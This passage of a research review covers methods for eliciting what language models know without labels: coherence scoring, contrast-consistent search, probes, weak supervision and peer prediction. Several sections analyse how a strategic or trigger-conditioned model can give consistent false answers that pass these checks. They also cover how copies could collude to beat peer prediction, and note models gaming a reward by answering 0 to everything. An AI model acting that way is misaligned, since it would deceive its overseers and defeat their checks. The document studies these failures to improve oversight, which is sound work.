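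Wen and colleagues have not answered the criticisms in detail. Their revised paper, from the same month as the follow-up, still ranks mutual predictability first and does not mention the failed reproduction, though the timing may explain the omission. In forum comments, Wen defends the general approach, arguing that eliciting what a model knows is a separate problem from supervising it on tasks people can't judge, and that unsupervised methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime".

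## February 2026: tests in which truth is not the most salient feature

Internal coherence maximization did well on benchmarks where correctness is a prominent difference between examples, about half of the training claims are true, and every claim is either right or wrong. Real tasks may lack all three properties. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests that remove these properties one at a time. No method they tried was reliable on any of the three kinds of test.

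### How the tests work

Canavan and colleagues imagine a developer who has a pretrained model, unlabeled examples of a hard task and labeled examples of a much easier one. During training, a method could not use the hard task's correct answers, its share of true claims, or any information about its distracting features.

Some of the methods prompt the model with the question alone, or with the question and a few examples labeled either at random or with the model's own earlier predictions. The prompts that reused predictions served as a substitute for internal coherence maximization. A claim's truth score is the log probability of "True" minus the log probability of "False". If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

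Other methods use the model's activations. Contrast-consistent search and the top principal component need only unlabeled contrast pairs. The researchers also train an easy-to-hard probe on labeled statements that one number is larger than another, then apply it unchanged to math solutions, political statements or computer commands. Prompts and probes with golden labels serve as performance ceilings.

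The researchers read the activations at the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on ordinary math problems. They needed golden labels to find that layer and to orient the unsupervised probes, so a developer without labels would probably get worse results. All the tests used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters and no written reasoning before its answers. The researchers did no fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to assistants like those that Wen and colleagues trained.

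### Features that stand out more than truth

Each prompt in the first test contained a school math problem from GSM8K, one right and one wrong solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then added a distraction that favored a randomly chosen solution, so the distraction carried no information about which was correct.

| Distraction | Change to the prompt | Change in accuracy for most methods |
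|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | The user is unsure but reports a professor's answer, which matches one solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's answer lowered accuracy the most because it stands out most to the model. They didn't measure salience separately, so the loss of accuracy is their only evidence for this explanation.

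Suppose a method picks the right solution 80% of the time without the professor's remark. If it copied the professor on a third of the questions, where he is right half the time, and kept its 80% accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy would fall to 70%. A ten-point loss therefore means that the method followed an uninformative remark on a large share of the questions.

This is a harder test than adding "Banana" to a prompt because a professor's answer often deserves some weight. In ordinary text, professors are right about school math far more than half the time. A few golden labels would show that this professor is no better than chance, but nothing in an unlabeled dataset does.

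Cluster normalization, which had reduced the effect of random added words in 2024, gave no appreciable improvement here. This may be because the professor names a different number in each problem, so his answers don't divide the activations into visible groups.

The activations may still contain the truth in such cases. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, an April 2026 preprint, discusses an earlier finding that truth probes transfer poorly to cases where a chat model goes along with a user's mistake, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.62. On one model, limiting the probe to a part of the activations that lying and sycophancy share raised the AUROC to 0.83. However, the researchers knew which distraction they were studying, and a developer with unlabeled data may not.

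#### Asking for one feature and getting another

The professor is an artificial addition, but the next two datasets already contain competing features. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has labels for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. The researchers asked about each feature in plain words, with claims such as "The given political statement is factually correct".

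When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked for factual accuracy, the answers still matched the leaning labels better, except for those from combinations of many principal components.

Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from a news site, gave a similar result. When the task was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. The exception this time was prompting with reused predictions.

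Wen and colleagues rely on the wording of the claims to specify the concept they want, and these results show that clear wording isn't always enough. The LIAR result may partly reflect missing knowledge, because checking a politician's statement often requires a particular statistic or date, which a model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned. If the model's answers contain little information about accuracy, even a weak party preference could dominate them. Without labels, a developer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the method had found the wrong feature.

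### A false belief that most people share

Canavan and colleagues include human beliefs among the features that could be more salient than truth, but none of their tests isolates one. Human beliefs are probably the most important case, because a false belief that most people hold is consistent, it appears throughout the pretraining text, and the people who check the results hold it too.

For much of the twentieth century, for example, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, before research showed that bacteria cause many of them. If a model were trained only on medical text from 1970, the old theory would appear throughout its training data. Labels based on that theory would mark it true that calm patients rarely get ulcers and that bland diets help, and false that antibiotics do. The labels would fit together well, and a doctor of the time would have approved them.

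A simplified calculation shows why mutual predictability offers little protection against labels that follow popular opinion instead of the truth. Suppose popular opinion is right on 90 of a dataset's 100 claims and wrong on the other 10. Before seeing any labels, the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "the labels follow popular opinion" and 0.3 to "the labels follow the truth". The labels on the first 90 claims fit both descriptions equally well, so they leave these probabilities unchanged.

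Suppose each description predicts its own labels with probability 0.95. For the first disputed claim, the popular label then has a probability of

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

so the search will probably choose it. That single label raises the probability that the labels follow popular opinion to about 0.98, and the popular label for the second disputed claim gets a probability of about 0.93. The search settles on popular opinion after one or two such labels. If the model had started out expecting the truth with a probability of 0.7, the same process would have led it to the correct labels. The result depends on what the model expects the question to mean, and coherence then amplifies that expectation.

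The best evidence against this worry is that Wen and colleagues' method did well on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. This evidence is limited because golden labels leaked and because the benchmark can include only misconceptions that somebody has already corrected. Those corrections probably also appear in the pretraining text, often with a phrase such as "contrary to popular belief". Misconceptions that nobody has noticed have no such corrections, and nobody could build a benchmark of them.

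### Training data with few counterexamples

Many safety tasks involve searching for rare events, such as a malicious program among thousands of harmless ones. Such data should be a problem for contrast-consistent search, because the method subtracts averages, which removes the information about truth when all the claims have the same label.

Suppose an activation value starts at +1 if a prompt is true and −1 if it is false, and then 3 is added if the prompt ends in "Yes" or subtracted if it ends in "No". The table lists the values for the "Yes" version first, then the "No" version.

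| Training set | Claim | Original values | Averages | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half correct | Correct | 4, −4 | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Half correct | Incorrect | 2, −2 | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| All incorrect | Incorrect | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| 99% correct | Correct | 4, −4 | 3.98, −3.98 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| 99% correct | Incorrect | 2, −2 | 3.98, −3.98 | −1.98, 1.98 |

In the balanced set, correct and incorrect claims have opposite signs. When every claim is incorrect, the probe has nothing left to learn from. When 99% of claims are correct, the rare incorrect ones still stand out individually, but truth contributes little to the variation across the set. The difference between the two versions has a variance of 0.16, compared with 4 in the balanced set, so almost any other feature could be more salient.

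On GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. Training on only correct solutions made contrast-consistent search and the top principal component significantly worse, as the argument predicts. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data.

The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as much more clearly wrong than others. The subtraction removes only the average, so these differences would remain, and a probe could learn from them. The model's representations of correct solutions would also have to vary less than those of wrong ones, which the tests didn't examine.

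#### Malicious computer commands

The more realistic test used sequences of ten commands from an earlier project on controlling AI agents. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote most of the commands while doing tasks on a computer. In the safe sequences it attempted the task, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The dataset has 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appears in both the training and test sets.

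The researchers used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and tested how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. With 99% or 100% safe data, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. The probe's score doesn't depend on the balance of the training set because it never uses that set.

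An AUROC of 0.75 is low for rare events. If a company screens 10,000 sequences and 100 are malicious, on average about 2,475 safe sequences would rank as more suspicious than a malicious one. At an AUROC of 0.87, about 1,290 still would.

The scores were already low on balanced data, so imbalance was only part of the problem. In a forum post about the paper, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the low scores to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths in this dataset, so a probe that detects length does not separate them.

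The data also contained an accidental clue. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have scored well just by recognizing that model's style. The unsupervised methods' low scores suggest that they made little use of this clue, but it might have contributed to the easy-to-hard probe's score of 0.87.

### Questions without a right answer

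A good method should give scores in the middle to claims that depend on values or are too hard for the model to judge. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty.

They measured how well each method ranked the math solutions, and then how much more the scores varied for math than for politics. The second measure is

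relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

where G is the set of scores for the math solutions, P is the set for the political claims, and Var is the variance. The table shows three simple cases in which half of each set gets each score.

| Scores for math | Scores for politics | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 1 and −1 | 0.94 |
| 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 0.50 |
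| 1 and −1 | 11 and 9 | 0.02 |

The first row shows roughly the result a developer would want. In the second, the method is as confident about political values as about arithmetic. In the third, it has mainly learned to distinguish the two subjects.

Several methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the math solutions, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. Contrast-consistent search mostly separated math from politics. Prompting with reused predictions ranked the math solutions well, but it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct.

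Reusing a model's predictions as examples can turn a slight preference into a consistent one. If the model slightly favors liberal answers at first, those labels become the examples in the next prompt, and the preference gets stronger each round. The final labels agree with one another, although none of the questions has a correct answer.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic, and that the difference between the subjects caused some of the failures. Mixing solvable and unsolvable questions from one subject would be a fairer test. A probe trained on golden labels, with 0.5 as the target for political claims, did well, so the activations contained enough information to separate the two kinds of question.

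### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve the probes, one of which was to add a small amount of outside supervision. They trained a probe to minimize a weighted sum of the contrast-consistent search loss on the unlabeled hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy number comparisons. The unlabeled examples should direct the probe to features that matter in the hard task, while the labels should exclude features unrelated to truth. The labels also indicate which group of statements is true, and the unsupervised loss can't determine this.

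The other idea is to combine many probes into an ensemble, in the hope that at least one detects truth. The researchers used 128 or 256 probes, with directions either chosen at random or taken from the principal components. They then took a weighted sum of the probes' scores, setting the weights in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no ground-truth labels. It adds probes one at a time and classifies the training set with each. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. Reversing the probes that disagree keeps them from canceling each other out. But a feature that many probes detect will dominate the sum, so the ensemble has the same weakness as the individual probes.

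The second way uses the easy labels to weight each probe in proportion to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), where the AUROC is measured on the number comparisons. With three probes at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the best one gets about 94% of the weight. But if one probe out of 128 scores 0.9 and the others 0.5, the best one gets only about 30%, so the result depends on whether the other probes' errors cancel out.

On LIAR, ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose answers matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. They had no such success on Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes so that each one's scores varied equally made the results worse on the math problems with the professor. Both remedies sometimes helped, but the best method varied by dataset, and picking it for a new task would require labels for that task.

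### How far easy labels can go

The easy-to-hard probe did best on the malicious commands, and earlier work also suggests that training on easy examples can carry over well to harder ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained or prompted models with easy questions and tested them on hard ones, measuring hardness mostly in human terms such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. On four datasets of science, math and general knowledge, easy data usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement over zero-shot prompting that hard data gave. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data brings out knowledge the model already has, regardless of difficulty. Easy labels can even work better than hard ones, because people make more mistakes on hard questions. They also found signs that performance may decline when the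 test questions are much harder than the training questions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models, using a method from educational testing that assigns each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

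A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two points lower has about 12%. The researchers sorted six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew, and it sometimes left the model worse than before. On one broad knowledge benchmark, training on the easiest tenth helped with nearby levels, but the benefit was gone or reversed by the middle of the range.

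The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On most of the benchmarks, Kordi and colleagues found almost no relation between what models and people find difficult, so the questions people consider easy include some that are hard for models. A developer who collects questions people consider easy therefore gets a wider range of difficulty for the model than the easiest tenth in the 2026 study. The seven models had also learned to follow instructions already, which leaves less latent ability to bring out, and each training set was small (one tenth of GSM8K's test set is about 130 problems).

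Neither study tests as large a jump as the one from comparing numbers to judging computer commands. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), published in April, shows that probes can fail on a much smaller jump. Its probes learned to classify simple factual statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, but in layers 4 to 10 they classified the negated versions backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Reporting the better of the two orientations would have turned the AUROC in those early layers into one close to 1.

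Easy labels also can't solve the problem of a shared false belief, because popular opinion and truth give the same answers wherever people are right, as with the two reporters in the vault example. Telling them apart requires questions on which most people are wrong and someone knows that they are.

#### Weak supervisors

Another approach accepts flawed labels on the hard task itself. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had small models label data and fine-tuned much larger models on those labels. The small model stood for a human supervisor and the large one for a future model that knows more. The central measure was

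performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the performance of the large model when trained on golden labels. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and this ceiling. Adding a loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they disagree with the supervisor, raised the recovered share to nearly 80%. This loss resembles the confidence loss in contrast-consistent search. Results were much worse for reward models, which matter most for training assistants.

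Hase and colleagues point out that the weak supervisor can be a misleading baseline. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model 75% without any training, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 67% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling (20 of 30 points), but only 33% of the gap between the untrained strong model and the ceiling (5 of 15 points).

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also warn that a student may be less likely to imitate a small model than to imitate people, because a model trained on human text has learned a great deal about human opinions and mistakes and little about GPT-2's mistakes. This is another case of the shared false belief problem, and it suggests that the experiments overstate how promising weak supervision will be with human supervisors.

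Later work has explored why a gap remains. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training for too long on weak labels. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), weak labels that are both wrong and confident can destabilize training entirely when the data differ from the supervisor's training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) argues theoretically that the student inherits less of the supervisor's error when the two models represent groups in the data differently. By that reasoning, a model trained on its own labels has the least protection from inherited error, because it is both supervisor and student.

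### Why these failures are silent

Canavan and colleagues could detect every failure because their test sets had golden labels. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where such labels don't exist, and without them a failed run can look like a successful one. A probe that tracks the professor's opinion can have a low loss, and labels that follow political leaning may contain no contradictions. Accuracy on easy questions may also stay high, because the unwanted feature can agree with the truth on those questions.

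Checking a sample by hand helps only with mistakes that people can recognize. The researchers give the example of a model used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the detector has learned to flag something else, such as long answers, reviewers may see that some flagged cases are harmless, but they have no way to find the violations it missed, so the failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

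Fixing one problem with a method can also leave it open to another. For example, a developer could balance a training set by having a weak classifier guess the labels and then sampling equal numbers of each. But the classifier might sort the examples by a feature more salient than truth, or assign confident labels to questions that have no answer.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties of the intended use. Such tests can show that a method is unsafe to rely on, but they can't prove it safe, because a real task may have a difficulty that the datasets lack. Newer models might represent truth or human opinion more prominently than the 2024 models in these tests. The tests also leave out models that might deliberately interfere with the elicitation.

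## When the model answers strategically

The failures described so far come from models that label data as well as they can. A strategic model instead chooses answers for their effect on its training or use. It can know the correct answer and give another, whereas a model with a sincere false belief has no better answer to give. If a strategic model's false answers follow a consistent policy, they agree with each other as well as honest ones do.

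### A false policy can score as well as an honest one

The four statements about harmlessness that Wen and colleagues use to explain their score are enough to show this. Suppose a model answers honestly about lying but has a policy of approving programs that cheat on their tests. It labels the two statements about lying correctly and reverses the two about hacking unit tests. These are the mixed labels from the earlier example. They break no rule, but they scored only −138.6 there because an honest model finds the mixture hard to predict. The strategic model expects the labels that its own policy produces. If it gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the score is

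50 × 4 × log 0.9 = −21.1

An honest model that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 gets the same score.

This happens because one model supplies both the labels and the probabilities used to score them, so the score measures how well the model predicts its own answers. Adding more claims or stricter rules doesn't help if the false policy also satisfies the rules. Rewards for confidence or for matching the majority have the same weakness, since a model can be confident in a false answer and give it every time.

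The accuracy guarantee that Qiu and colleagues proved supports the same conclusion, because it weakens as the model assigns lower probability to the correct labels. In their units, a correct label contributes 0.15 bits to this weakening if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if the probability is 0.1. The guarantee also assumes some correct labels from an outside source, which a fully unsupervised method doesn't have.

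A policy that affects few answers is especially hard to notice. If 20 of 1,000 labels are deliberately false, someone who checks 50 labels at random has about a 35% chance of missing all 20, and a search for contradictions would find nothing.

### Does a pretrained model have a reason to lie?

Wen and colleagues use pretrained models with no further training unless they state otherwise. This suggests a defense of the method, because answering strategically requires a preference about what happens after the answer. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word of a fixed text, and its predictions don't change what the text contains. The model therefore has no preference about what kind of assistant its labels later produce. An assistant trained with reinforcement learning is different, because its training favored outputs for the score they earned.

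The argument is a good reason to prefer pretrained models for labeling, but it doesn't rule out false labels. A pretrained model predicts what a writer would say, and writers do have stakes in their answers. If a prompt reads like the work of a careless or dishonest person, the model is likely to continue with careless or dishonest answers. Mallen and Belrose describe a related risk in fine-tuning, where a model trained partly on insecure code may learn to write insecure code whenever the prompt resembles low-quality code. Such a model gains nothing from its errors, but its labels could be as false and coherent as those of a strategic model.

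The argument is also about the training objective, which doesn't determine everything a model learns. To predict people who plan and deceive, a model needs some internal representation of planning and deception. It is an open question whether a pretrained model ever uses this representation for goals of its own, and its coherence score doesn't show whether it does. Recent web text also includes a lot of writing by AI assistants, so a pretrained model may have learned from the outputs of models trained on rewards.

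Finally, many of the methods go beyond pretrained models. The fine-tuning variant of internal coherence maximization and the rewards for confidence or majority answers all train a model on its own output. The models that learned to answer 0 to every problem show that a model can learn to exploit such a reward without any planning. Developers would also like to question finished assistants about what they know, and the argument doesn't cover those assistants.

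### Reading activations instead of answers

Internal coherence maximization, reused predictions and majority votes all depend on the model's outputs, so whatever policy shapes those outputs also shapes the results of these methods. Contrast-consistent search was meant to avoid this by reading the model's activations instead, but in 2022 Burns and colleagues had no lying models to test it on.

Using activations doesn't remove the ambiguity on its own. A strategic model has to represent both the correct answer and the answer it is going to give. A probe that reads either one could assign confident, opposite values to "Yes" and "No", and so satisfy the losses of contrast-consistent search. Experiments are needed to determine which one a probe finds.

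#### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose built "quirky" models for such experiments. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rule for sums, a result counts as correct if its first digit is one too high, so the model should say that 25 + 31 = 66 is true. For reviews, Bob's answer depends only on whether the text contains a word from a list of positive words.

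The models still held the correct answers when they answered as Bob. On hard questions, a probe trained with correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862 on activations from Bob's prompts, compared with 0.867 on Alice's.

In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between false and truthful behavior each probe closed:

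share recovered = (AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

The lower figure comes from a probe trained on Bob's false labels, and the upper one from a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts. The unsupervised probes were also trained on all the questions, including Bob's, which is how these methods are supposed to work. The table gives averages over models and datasets. The AUROCs of the unsupervised probes follow from the formula.

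| Probe | Training questions | Share recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% | 0.79 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | All | 15% | 0.58 |
| Top principal component | All | 36% | 0.65 |

The unsupervised probes did much better when someone had picked out questions the model answered truthfully. Mallen and Belrose conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". Even the weaker results depended on correct labels to decide which direction meant "true". A developer who doesn't know when a model answers falsely would face the conditions in the last two rows, without labels to choose the direction.

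The unsupervised probes were also sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced the single prompt format for Mistral 7B with ten or more differently worded ones, the share recovered by contrast-consistent search, trained on Alice's easy questions, fell from 67% to about −1%. The share recovered by the top principal component, trained on the same questions, fell from 59% to about 6%. The supervised probe on contrast pairs still recovered 83%. When every prompt ended with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct, contrast-consistent search recovered 52% and the top principal component 64%.

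One result favors the unsupervised probes. In later layers, they rarely learned to predict what the model would say instead of what was true, while supervised probes sometimes did. An unsupervised probe that worked well on Alice's easy questions usually worked on Bob's too. Mallen and Belrose suggest looking for a supervised method with the same tendency.

They also tried to detect false answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for a new question fell outside that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The method needs a set of questions that the model answers honestly, because if the model followed its false policy on those too, the policy would become part of the normal pattern.

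#### How far the evidence goes

Quirky models' false answers are not strategic. A name triggers a learned rule, and training did not reward the models for hiding the truth from a probe. The fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead, the share recovered by the best probe fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. The experiments show that accurate activations can exist alongside false outputs, but not that the activations would stay readable in a model under pressure to conceal what it knows.

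In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. Neither the model's prompt nor its training data states the word. The researchers recovered it both by questioning alone and by examining the model's internal computation. They call this a proof of concept, and a single hidden word is much simpler than a policy about which claims to call true.

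Other recent projects train or search for a separate way to access the model's knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model with access to the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its benchmarks and measures whether the direction it finds in the activations stays the same when a question is reworded. That is another consistency check, and a planned false answer could pass it, since a model with a stable policy would give the same false answer to both wordings.

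### Peer prediction

If a model can't be trusted to grade its own answers, other models might grade them. Peer prediction, developed for settings such as crowdsourcing, rewards people for honest reports that nobody can check. It scores a report by how well it helps predict someone else's report on the same question.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two informants each judge it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

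0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

An expert who knows this reads the first informant's report and predicts that the second will match it with probability 0.68. The first informant's score is the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the second informant's actual report. If both are honest, the expected score is

0.68 × log 0.68 + 0.32 × log 0.32 = −0.63

If the first informant alone reports the opposite of what it believes, the reports match only 32% of the time. The expert still expects a match, so the expected score falls to

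0.32 × log 0.68 + 0.68 × log 0.32 = −0.90

An informant who lies alone therefore gets a lower score. But if both informants always lie, their reports again match 68% of the time and the score returns to −0.63. If both always say "true", their reports always match and they score log 0.68 = −0.39, which is higher than the score for honesty.

#### A version for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea to language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question. An expert model estimates the probability of one participant's exact answer twice, with and without seeing another participant's answer, and the score is the difference:

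score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source is the participant being scored, and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. Before each prediction, the expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how their answers relate.

Subtracting the second term removes the reward for predictable, uninformative answers, as long as the expert knows how the participants behave. The table gives the expected score in the example with two informants.

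| Behavior | Without subtraction | With subtraction, expert expects honesty | With subtraction, expert knows the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −0.63 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Only the source lies | −0.90 | −0.21 | 0.07 |
| Both always lie | −0.63 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Both always say "true" | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0 |

An expert who knows that both informants always say "true" learns nothing from the first report, so the score is zero. A consistent lie scores as high as an honest report, because an expert who knows that an informant always reverses the truth can reverse the report and get the same information.

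Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by being the only one to deviate. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward, but another can give the same reward, as in the third row. Their theorem therefore gives participants a reason not to lie alone, but no reason to prefer everyone being honest to everyone lying consistently. They acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

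#### What the experiments found

Most of their experiments include honest participants, which is the favorable case. In one, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then ranked answers using peer prediction among four copies of the model, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

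They also found that the method often worked better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on the source, and its prediction gets much better if the source is honest and much worse if the source is deceptive. An ordinary judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

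The results depended on the choice of expert, though. When the participants were one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. In another test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, the highest in the comparison. Qiu, Carroll and Allen note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but this doesn't explain a negative one. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, which brings back a small amount of outside evaluation.

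Most of the deceptive participants had been prompted to give false but convincing answers. To test a less artificial case, the researchers used a model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained with human feedback in 2024. Chandna and colleagues later criticized the conditions of that training. The pattern was similar, with weaker experts better at telling the trained model from the original.

### Collusion between copies

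The two-informant example also shows when peer prediction should fail. Suppose there are four informants, liars always reverse the truth, and the expert expects honesty. Each informant's score is the average over its three partners.

| Liars among four | Average score of a liar | Average score of an honest informant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.21 |

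Qiu, Carroll and Allen found nearly the same pattern with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert. One deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers mostly still scored better, but the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

Results from those deceptive copies probably understate the problem. Each copy was told to make up something false, but none was told to match the others, and there are usually many ways to be wrong in a long written response. Copies of a strategic model would have the same parameters and therefore the same policy, so they could give the same false answers without communicating.

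Adding more copies wouldn't fix this. A second theorem by Qiu, Carroll and Allen shows that honesty is still approximately the best choice when participants and experts have different expectations, if the pool is large enough. In one illustrative case, with four possible answers and moderate disagreement, their formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the theorem assumes that the participants' and experts' expectations are independent draws from a population, and a thousand copies of one model amount to a single draw.

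Copies also share honest mistakes. If two informants always give the same answer, right or wrong, and the expert can't predict it without seeing one of their answers, the score is log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69. Because they are alike, they score about ten times as high as the two independent, honest informants in the example, even if their answers are wrong.

Internal coherence maximization is the extreme case, because all the answers it compares come from one model. It compares answers to different questions, whereas peer prediction compares different models' answers to the same question. Peer prediction offers more protection when the participants have less in common. Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested it on a mixture of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, with an honest and a deceptive version of each, and weaker experts again did better. But half of the participants were honest by design, and a developer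 with several untrusted models wouldn't know how many were honest.
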